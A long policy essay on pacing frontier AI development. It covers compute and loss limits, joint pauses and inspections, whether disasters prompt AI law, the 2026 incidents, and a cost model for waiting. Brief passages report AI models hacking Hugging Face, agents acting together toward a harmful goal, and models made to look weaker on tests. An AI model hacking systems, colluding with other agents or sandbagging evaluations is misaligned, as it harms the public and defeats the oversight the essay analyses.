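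Loss is attractive because developers already measure it and it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed the company's own loss figures and offered to work with others on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit by itself. It misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them toward reinforcement learning. The loss figure does not cover this later stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and carry out tasks.

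A developer could therefore stop the first stage just short of the limit and put the saved computing power into the second. It might also leave certain kinds of text out of the training data to lower the model's score on the official test. A usable limit would also need tests of the finished model, which the parties would have to keep changing.

Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a broader plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face hack showed how a group of agents could pursue a harmful goal together. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The plan would first give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards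 and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This position puts companies in democratic countries roughly in the first version of the payoff table, where each would slow down if it trusted the others. Relations with China look more like the second version, since Amodei would keep export controls even while seeking cooperation on safety.

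The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants an international halt because its researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, so a slower race would still end badly. In 2025 they drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. People who doubt this view of the technical problem might still support a halt because they fear war, misuse or a dangerous concentration of power.

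Amodei and MIRI disagree chiefly about whether a slowdown would give developers enough time to learn to build such systems safely. If it would, a halt gives up large benefits for little extra safety; if not, a moderate limit may only postpone the danger. No pilot can settle this question, though safety research during a slowdown might provide some evidence.

A halt at 10²⁴ operations would also be much harder to verify than the limits in most American bills. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of that size would need about 320 H100 chips for 90 days, compared with 32,000 for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The draft depends on the chip-based checks described under "Compute tracking", which inspectors have barely begun to practice. It also needs the agreement of the governments and companies with the most to lose, so it faces very strong political resistance.

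### What developers and governments can rehearse now

Measurement is the easiest part of a limit to pilot. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss trends, but an outside team would have to test their models on the same undisclosed text before anyone could compare the results reliably. The team could then ask each company to try to make a model look weaker than it is. If the companies succeeded undetected, governments would know not to base a treaty on that measure.

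Inspectors also learn little from capability scores about how soon the next model will arrive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If two companies reported these figures using common definitions for six months, evaluators could check whether changes in them predicted faster progress.

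Inspection has already had a partial trial at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, describes examining internal evidence on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended heavily on redacted information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

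Outside evaluators can therefore examine a developer's confidential material and still be unable to show others why their conclusions are right. This would be a serious obstacle under a treaty, because a rival government would have to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see. A useful next trial would send two teams from different countries to the same company. The teams would examine the same material separately and seal their conclusions before comparing them. If they usually agreed, governments would have more reason to accept findings without seeing the secret evidence behind them.

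A joint pause would test whether developers can stop at the same time and prove it. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of a proposed legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successor. A rule inside one company provides little evidence about coordination, so the next step would be for two or more developers to suspend frontier training for the same 14 days, though they could keep serving customers. Inspectors would measure how long it took to confirm that training had stopped and how often they mistook ordinary work for a training run. With the developers' consent, the organizers could add the hidden-job test described under "Compute tracking".

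The pause would cost little compared with the sums at stake. Leaving 32,000 H100s idle for 14 days would waste about $21.5 million if they rent for $2 an hour each, and a developer could reduce that loss by using many of them for other work. Antitrust law may be a bigger problem, because competitors can violate it by agreeing to restrict their output. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination will need government support. A government could remove much of the antitrust risk by organizing the pause itself under clear legal authority.

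Even a successful pause would make a permanent limit look easier to maintain than it would be. Developers have little reason to cheat when they can resume training in two weeks, and cheating becomes more valuable the longer everyone else holds back. The organizers could run a longer second pause without announcing its end date, but a developer that expected a breakthrough might refuse to join.

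## Whether a crisis can be relied on to bring change

The record of past disasters supports only a weaker version of the view that a disaster will bring about agreement on a binding limit on AI where argument has not. Many supporters of such a limit hold the stronger view, as do some serious analysts.

### The case that deep change needs a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which they published for Chatham House, a British policy institute, in March, before that summer's AI incidents. They argue that governments lack binding global rules because their interests conflict, so better summits and clearer principles will not help much. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights. Middle powers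 such as Britain care more about access to the technology than about restraining it.

Governments also spend far less on AI oversight than the companies they would have to supervise spend on infrastructure. Industry estimates put the large cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which those companies would spend in about two hours at that rate. Wilkinson and colleagues add that trust in governments, media and scientists has fallen, so countries struggle to agree even on the facts.

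They argue that a crisis can break this deadlock because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes inaction look damaging. Four factors affect how much change follows. Framing determines whether people see an isolated fault or a shared danger. Somebody needs enough legitimate authority to decide quickly. Pathways for carrying out the decision, such as legal powers and international forums, need to exist already. Finally, the main players' incentives have to stay aligned after the fear passes. These factors overlap with the conditions that the newsletter The Option Space drew from Chernobyl and other treaty cases.

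The 2008 financial crisis fits all four factors. Banks failed in every major economy at about the same time, so no government could treat the problem as a rival's misfortune. Central banks and finance ministries had the expertise and emergency powers to act. Governments turned an existing group, the Financial Stability Forum, into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on new rules for how much capital banks must hold (Basel III). Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

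WannaCry is a weaker example. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and the government later centralized its handling of cyber emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack led to little international governance. They credit it with clarifying that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, but a UN expert group had already drawn up the relevant norms by 2015.

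The paper's third case is Covid-19, which was large enough to force cooperation but largely failed to do so. The cases suggest that a crisis speeds up decisions that existing institutions can make. They give less support to the stronger claim that rapid global progress may be possible only after a crisis, since all three began with one. The paper also mentions a counterexample, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Negotiators had had a draft ready for years, and no sudden disaster preceded the agreement.

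### How often disasters lead to law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The standard work is Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compares American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By Birkland's definition, a focusing event is also relatively rare, and the public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers, so officials have little chance to manage the news.

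Birkland found that the response to a disaster depended heavily on who was organized to use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers had long wanted a national program to reduce earthquake damage, and each large earthquake gave them a chance to press for it. Hurricanes often did more harm, but no comparable group of experts was organized around them, and Congress concentrated on relief for the victims.

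The size of a disaster is a poor predictor of the size of the legal response, as two oil spills show. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been trying since the 1970s to pass a comprehensive law on oil spills, but members disagreed over whether it should override state laws. In August 1990 it passed one that left state laws in place, with no votes against the final version. The *Deepwater Horizon* explosion of 2010 killed 11 workers and released about 12 times as much oil. The House passed a drilling-safety bill that July, but the Senate never voted on it, and the Interior Department issued most of the new safety rules.

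People who look back from famous laws to the disasters behind them will overestimate how often disasters lead to laws. Suppose a country has 100 disasters in a century, ten of which lead to major laws, and passes two other major laws without a disaster. Then 10 of the 12 laws, or 83%, followed a disaster, but only 10% of the disasters led to a law. The 10% figure is the one that matters to someone waiting for a disaster to bring about a law.

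It is hard to calculate how often crises change the law, because researchers first need a complete list of events that might have changed it. American mass shootings are an exception, since they are common and 50 state legislatures can respond to them. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by 15%. Republican-controlled legislatures also passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while the study found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures.

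Countries also drew different lessons from the Fukushima accident in 2011. According to AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled a list of past disasters and their results, Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, while Germany decided to close all of its reactors. The accident did Germany no physical harm, but the country could return to a nuclear phase-out that an earlier government had adopted in 2002. A later government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. American regulators approved two new reactors in February 2012.

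Even when a law passes, it may take years to have any effect. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline, which caused shortages across the southeastern United States. Within weeks, federal officials ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. In March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of further attacks, Congress passed a law to extend the requirement to other critical industries. The agency responsible for the detailed rules missed its October 2025 deadline, so the wider requirement had still not taken effect more than four years after the pipeline attack.

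### How an AI disaster could fail as a warning

Some features of AI make a useful warning less likely. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that good safeguards may stop the small harms that would otherwise alert the public. Amateurs who want to misuse a model give up, but a determined group gets around the safeguards or steals a model and modifies it. The first visible harm could then be enormous. Before that, experts would see the danger growing through a series of near misses, but these would rarely make national headlines.

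The public may also not realize that AI was involved. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of unusually skilled criminals, and investigators may need months to discover AI's role. By then, legislators may have passed a law about network security and moved on. Leicht therefore wants policy organizations to get much better at identifying AI's part in a disaster while people are still paying attention.

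Third, the event may raise the wrong issue. If a faked video of a politician caused a market panic, legislators might regulate online platforms and do nothing about dangerous capabilities. Mass layoffs would bring unions and employers into the policy debate, and they may have little interest in frontier safety. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most because parties take positions and draft laws that shape their response to every later one. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built in the 1930s against the kind of attack it had faced in the previous war.

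Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that events persuade anyone by themselves. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has accepted another explanation or lost interest. People recognize such an event as a warning only if it confirms an idea of the danger that they already have. A comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People may disagree about whether the same event is evidence of a dangerous AI or just a minor bug.

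The same problem arises with the most extreme danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people could easily conclude that superintelligence was not the problem. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, for example, companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

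If Anyone Builds It also notes that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. The example suggests that politicians can use a crisis to advance almost any plan they already have. This gives supporters of a ban on superintelligence some hope of using a crisis to achieve one, but people with worse plans have just as much reason for hope.

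Some advocates of a halt to AI development have turned these concerns into a checklist for an effective warning. It has to come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, surprise people, be clearly connected with AI, and turn people against further development rather than toward it. The table rates the events they discuss on four of these criteria, and the ratings are judgments based on their arguments.

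| Event | Strong impression | Sudden | Connected with AI | Turns people against AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since even a pandemic's origin can stay disputed | Unlikely, since people would want AI's help with treatments |
| AI in military command | Weak, because much of it is secret | No | Yes | Unlikely, since commanders would want more of it |
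| Armed police robots | Yes | Doubtful, since their use may spread gradually | Doubtful, since people may blame the police or the manufacturer | Uncertain |
| Cyberattack on power or water | Yes, if it disrupts daily life | Uncertain, since such attacks already happen | Likely | Uncertain, since defenders would also want AI |

Every event in the table has at least one serious weakness. The pandemic makes by far the strongest impression but does badly in the last two columns. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while developers continued their work.

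A long checklist can make success look less likely than it is. If an event has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the six criteria, it has a 26% chance of meeting them all. If five such events occur, however, the chance that at least one meets them all is 78%. In practice the criteria are related, since an event that makes a strong impression is also more likely to be investigated quickly. If Leicht's argument about the first shock is right and the first event settles everyone's position, the relevant figure is closer to 26% than to 78%.

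### Whether laws passed in a crisis are good ones

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government expanded during each major crisis of the twentieth century and never returned to its earlier path of growth. Emergency powers are a clear example. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. Forty years later, a Senate committee found that Roosevelt's emergency and three later ones were still in force, and that the president could use about 470 special powers.

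Export controls have a similar history. The main law authorizing them lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept them in force under a declared national emergency until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Officials used the same system against Anthropic in June 2026. Higgs's concern applies more strongly to a power to withdraw models than to a duty to report incidents, because a later administration could use that power to punish a company it disliked.

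Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators write financial laws soon after a crash, when they know least about what caused it. They adopt proposals that advocates already had, whether or not those proposals address the cause, and the ordinary obstacles to legislation then make mistakes hard to correct. Her main example is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the board that supervises financial auditors. President Bush signed it in July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom disclosed its accounting fraud. In an earlier paper, Romano found that existing research gave little support to several of the act's main provisions, including the ban on auditors selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. She proposes that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them.

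John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a hasty law is often the only kind available. In normal times a few large firms have strong reasons to lobby, while millions of investors each have too little at stake to organize. A crash briefly reverses this advantage and regulators become strict, but they gradually relax as the public loses interest. An expiry date would therefore give the industry a second chance to lobby against the law after public attention had faded.

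Evidence on Sarbanes–Oxley does not settle the dispute. Coates and Srinivasan, in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), reviewed more than 120 studies. Compliance costs had fallen over time and financial reporting seemed to have improved, but researchers could not establish whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Congress had applied many provisions to most public companies at nearly the same time, which left few good comparison groups. Both sides should recognize this as a drawback of laws passed in a crisis, since legislators in a hurry rarely plan how to evaluate them.

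Laws passed in a crisis should be compared with the laws that legislatures actually pass in quiet times, which can also be poor. California passed SB 53 without a disaster, and lobbying made the law so narrow that it did not cover the first serious incident. Legislatures may be too generous to the industry in quiet times and may give officials too much power in a crisis. A crisis can produce a good law, but Congress took 17 months to finish one after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, even though it had years of earlier bills to work from.

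### What the events of 2026 changed

The AI incidents of 2026 were warnings rather than catastrophes, so they test whether warnings are enough to bring change, but not what Wilkinson and colleagues say about a full crisis.

There were plenty of warnings. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer, and more reports of misbehaving agents followed. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety described a surge in public attention in its newsletter. ARI wrote to the Senate that month that the incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts together "demand a strong response".

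Congress seemed ready to consider an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one within days. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, though perhaps not quickly.

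The election calendar left Congress little time to act on AI. Shutt (2026) explained in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* that members had come back for a short session and would then campaign until mid-November. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

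Senator John Kennedy still planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring companies to have a kill switch that they, not the government, would control. A single senator can block such a request by objecting. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that any other AI bill would be impossible before the midterms, and probably in the lame duck session between the election and January.

The House did pass one AI-related bill that week, but it concerned electricity. It would require state regulators to consider, though not necessarily adopt, a rule that data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. At the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs was the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Household bills are a legitimate concern, but this outcome is close to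 what Leicht feared, because public anxiety about AI was high and the issue that advanced had little to do with models escaping control.

The White House moved faster because fewer people had to agree. On 29 September President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), alongside the companies' voluntary accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later Trump announced the new task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

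| Response in 2026 | Who had to agree | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California order, September | The governor | Tells state agencies to develop new safety rules |
| Company accord, 29 September | The White House and six companies | Promises audits and internal controls, with no legal penalty |
| US–China channel, late September | Two governments | Provides for reports of AI incidents, without a treaty |
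| Bill on data centers' energy costs, 16 September | The House, with the Senate and president still to act | Would make state regulators consider a standard |
| Federal safety law for frontier developers | Both houses and usually the president | None passed by 4 December |

The pattern fits the earlier ranking of routes by friction. The warnings prompted a governor, a president and several companies to act, but they did not get a frontier safety law through Congress. People also disagreed on the remedy. ARI saw the warnings as a reason for binding standards, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, and the administration saw them as a reason to let companies police themselves. This supports Elmore's claim that people interpret events through what they already believe, although OpenAI and Governor Newsom did change their positions.

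The hack fit Leicht's doubts about attribution and near misses less well. OpenAI's role became public within weeks, and the incident received a great deal of attention although it injured nobody. Attribution may have been unusually easy because OpenAI had its own records of what its models had done. A criminal group using a stolen or open model would have no reason to keep such records or share them.

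Each of Wilkinson and colleagues' four factors was only partly present. People disagreed about whether they were facing a security lapse or an early loss of control. The White House had authority, but it kept the review framework secret, which made that authority harder to trust. Executive orders and state law provided pathways for some measures, but Congress had no federal AI regulator to strengthen. Incentives were mixed because some companies wanted common rules and the president preferred voluntary ones.

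### A window, a slow build-up or neither

Eleven AI bills were waiting for a House vote in mid-September. No frontier safety bill had become law by 4 December, although the proposals had become stronger. All three of the main bills left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable shift, and one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican sponsor. The chip bills attached to the annual defense bill were closer to passing, but members had been working on them long before the summer's incidents.

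Observers described the window differently even while it was supposedly open. Everett and Gold called it nearly shut. A month later, in October, Hashim wrote that it "feels wide open" and warned that a weak bill could close it. The two accounts are compatible, because Everett and Gold meant the time left before an election and Hashim meant the willingness to act.

The bills had become more demanding by December. In a typical short window, attention should have faded by then, and sponsors should have been weakening their bills to save parts of them. The change looks more like pressure building up behind institutional friction, but the evidence is still thin. It covers only three months, new incidents kept the subject in the news, and the midterms changed what members expected they could pass. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one, as the research on mass shootings suggests.

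Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump will still be able to veto bills, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the old Congress ends.

It is too early to say that the warnings failed in Congress. If a frontier safety law took as long after the July hack as the oil-spill law took after the *Exxon Valdez*, it would pass in December 2027. A law passed by then without a worse incident would count against the view that deep change needs a crisis. If Congress acts only after a much more harmful event, that view will look stronger. If public interest fades and the new bills also stall, Congress will have missed the opportunity it had in 2026.

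## Calculating the cost of waiting for a crisis

A government that expects a crisis to make a rule easier to pass still has to decide whether the wait is worth it. Waiting has five drawbacks: the harm of the crisis itself, further harm before new rules take effect, the chance that the first crisis is unrecoverable, the growing difficulty of changing an entrenched industry, and the mistakes in hasty rules. But waiting also avoids the burden of an early rule that may prove needless or wrong, and it lets the government learn from the crisis about which rule to adopt.

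### The sum for one more year

A government can reconsider its decision every year, so it is simplest to calculate the cost of waiting one more year. Let p be the yearly chance of a crisis without the rule, e the fraction by which the rule cuts that chance, and u the share of crises that are unrecoverable. If a recoverable crisis does harm H and an unrecoverable one does harm U, the average harm is h = (1 − u)H + uU. The rule costs c a year. After a recoverable crisis, the legislature needs L years to get the rule into effect, pays E extra to change an entrenched industry, loses R through hasty drafting, and gains information worth I. The net cost of waiting a year is then

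W = (peh − c) + p(1 − u) × [L(peh − c) + E + R − I]

The first part is the harm the rule would have prevented this year, minus the rule's cost. The second part covers what follows if a recoverable crisis happens. If W is positive, acting early costs less than waiting.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the yearly chance of a crisis is 5% and the rule would halve it. One crisis in ten is unrecoverable. A recoverable crisis costs 100 points and an unrecoverable one costs 1,000. The rule costs 4 points a year, and the lag is two years. Without the rule, the yearly chance of a recoverable crisis is therefore 4.5%.

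| Effect of waiting one more year | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable crises that the rule would have prevented | 2.5% × 90% × 100 | +2.25 |
| Unrecoverable crises that the rule would have prevented | 2.5% × 10% × 1,000 | +2.50 |
| Further harm during the lag | 4.5% × 2 × 4.75 | +0.43 |
| Difficulty of changing an entrenched industry | 4.5% × 20 | +0.90 |
| Mistakes in hasty rules | 4.5% × 10 | +0.45 |
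| Cost of the early rule, saved this year and during the lag | 4 + (4.5% × 2 × 4) | −4.36 |
| Information from the crisis | 4.5% × 20 | −0.90 |
| **Net cost of waiting** | | **+1.27** |

With these numbers, acting early is slightly better than waiting for a crisis. Unrecoverable crises account for the largest loss, although they are only a tenth of all crises. The lag adds little loss because a crisis probably won't happen in any given year.

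There is a 60% chance that no crisis happens in ten years. A government that waited for one would spend an average of about eight of those years with neither a crisis nor a rule, for a net loss of about 10 points. Most of the unprotected time comes before a crisis, although people who plan to act after one often picture the months that follow it.

The calculation starts on the day an early rule could take effect. It assumes that the danger stays constant and that the legislature eventually adopts the same rule. It also leaves out discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones.

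### Where the answer flips

If the other numbers stay the same, waiting becomes the better choice when the yearly chance of a crisis falls below about 3.9%, when fewer than about 4.7% of crises are unrecoverable, when the rule costs more than about 5.2 points a year, or when it cuts the chance of a crisis by less than about 38%. The next table shows the most an early rule could cost, in points a year, before waiting became the better choice.

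| Yearly chance of a crisis | None unrecoverable | 10% unrecoverable | 30% unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 10.3 | 19.1 |

A rule that costs 4 points is worth adopting early in five of the twelve cases, so two people can agree on the rule's entire text and still disagree about when to adopt it. The evidence won't resolve that disagreement soon. Bommasani and colleagues say that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm in some cases, but that experts disagree on how likely this is.

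The rule's cost is easier to estimate, and it varies widely between mechanisms. Suppose one point is $1 billion, so that a recoverable crisis costs $100 billion. An incident-reporting rule that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a crisis by about a hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. A limit on AI development could cost far more. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a limit that reduced growth by a tenth of a percentage point would cost about $30 billion, or 30 points, in the first year, which is more than any figure in the table.

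Supporters of such a limit would reply that $1 trillion is far too low for an unrecoverable crisis. With the other numbers unchanged, a limit costing 30 points a year would be worth adopting early if an unrecoverable crisis cost more than about $11 trillion, roughly four months of American output. Someone who thinks AI could kill most people would put the harm much higher. But if the harm is large enough, this calculation would justify almost any rule that might help, at almost any cost. The argument then has to be about whether the rule reduces the danger, which can't be determined from the size of the harm.

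### How long the lag lasts

The lag after a disaster has two parts, the time a legislature takes to pass a law and the time before the law's duties apply. The table gives both for five American cases, in months from the event.

| Event | Months to a federal law | Months until a major duty applied |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | 8 | 8 (evidence that new drugs are safe) |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | 17 | 47 (spill-response plans from tanker owners) |
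| WorldCom fraud, June 2002 | 1 | 29 (reports on companies' financial controls) |
| Lehman Brothers collapse, September 2008 | 22 | 82 (ban on banks trading for their own profit) |
| Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | 10 | More than 53 (reports of cyberattacks in critical industries) |

Across the five cases, the median time from the disaster was 10 months to a law and 47 months to the duty taking effect. In four of them, the wait between the law and the duty was longer than the wait for the law. WorldCom is the clearest example, because Congress acted within five weeks but large companies did not have to report on their financial controls for more than two years. Some other duties in these laws began sooner. The sample leaves out disasters that never led to a law, so it understates the expected wait for one.

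The AI bills now before Congress would also take effect after a delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. If Congress waited for a crisis, the 18 months would begin only after the crisis and the debate that followed.

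AI can improve a lot in 18 months. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, the best score would rise 21 points in 18 months, about twice the gap between o1-mini, released in September 2024, and o3, released seven months later. Over the median lag of 47 months, it would rise about 55 points.

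Progress has also sped up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the trend at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so 18 months used to bring only about 12 points. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend. That month METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If that pace continued, 18 months would bring as much progress on such tasks as three years at the earlier pace. The estimate covers one company, and success on well-specified tasks is not the same as danger, but a rule written for today's models could easily be out of date before it took effect.

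Faster progress could also increase the danger during the wait. Suppose the yearly chance of a crisis is 3% now and rises by half a percentage point each year. Waiting is the better choice today, but the chance will pass the 3.9% threshold in about 21 months. A law that takes effect 18 months after it passes would have to pass within about three months to be in force by then. If the government waited until the chance reached the threshold to pass the law, it would take effect 18 months too late.

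Other crises may also follow the first, because other companies' models have the same weakness or because criminals copy the method. If the chance of another crisis during the two-year lag were 20% a year instead of 5%, the net cost of waiting would double, from about 1.3 points a year to about 2.6.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

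Leaded gasoline, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, and two years later public health experts warned that it might poison people. They could not show that the small amounts of lead in exhaust did harm. By the time researchers had better evidence, in the 1960s and 1970s, car makers had designed their engines for leaded gasoline and refineries had invested in making it. The United States began reducing the lead in gasoline in the 1970s but did not fully ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996.

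Collingridge advised decision makers to choose options that would let them notice a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. In the sum above, this means reducing the entrenchment cost E, for example by making sure hospitals can still treat patients if they switch off an AI system.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) add in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that waiting for better information can make a strong rule harder to justify, even if the danger is real. They expect AI systems that spread quickly and connect to many other systems to pose a problem similar to that of a pandemic. Closing a border can work while there are few cases, when officials know little about the disease. Later they know much more, but the disease has already spread and closing the border may achieve little.

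By this argument, the rule's effect, e, can shrink while legislators wait. In the example, a rule that would halve the danger today is worth adopting. If waiting three years meant it would cut the danger by only 30%, it would no longer be worth adopting, and what legislators had learned in the meantime would be about a rule that no longer worked well. This is most plausible for rules about things that people can copy. A limit on publishing a model's weights is useless once they are published, but an audit can still find flaws in a model that millions of people use.

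### What economic models recommend

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. In their models, slow adoption usually requires early rules, because companies would otherwise move too fast. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

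Society learns simply by watching. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then each year without one reduces μ according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The numerical example starts with a 20% probability, μ, that a disaster is coming, and assumes that such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. If none occurs, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back, and that the yearly damage is one to five times what those sectors produce with it.

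A planner should adopt the technology in a sector once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The least dangerous sectors adopt it first, and adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises the growth rate by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises the rate by 1.8 points.

A better technology should take longer to adopt for two reasons. Its possible damage grows along with its abilities, and when future output is growing very fast, a few years' delay sacrifices little output compared with what a disaster would destroy. In the same example, the formula implies that the first sectors switch after about nine years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower, so the faster one starts earlier but finishes later. The result also depends on large damages. When a sector's damage is smaller than its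 output, faster growth favors more adoption, though it should still be gradual.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need detailed information about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox" that is almost the reverse of the British kind. Low-risk sectors may use the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones may not use it until a set date. They prove that, under their assumptions, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, though the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

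The model's most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that the advice can reverse if people discover harms by using the technology. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adopters can reverse their decision.

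A small example shows why being able to stop using a technology matters. Suppose a hidden harm becomes visible after 1,000 company-years of use. Discovery takes ten years if 100 companies use the technology and one year if 1,000 do. The amount of harmful use before discovery is the same in both cases. If every company can then stop, fast adoption reveals the harm nine years earlier without any additional harmful use. If half of them cannot stop, fast adoption leaves 500 companies unable to stop, compared with 50 under slow adoption.

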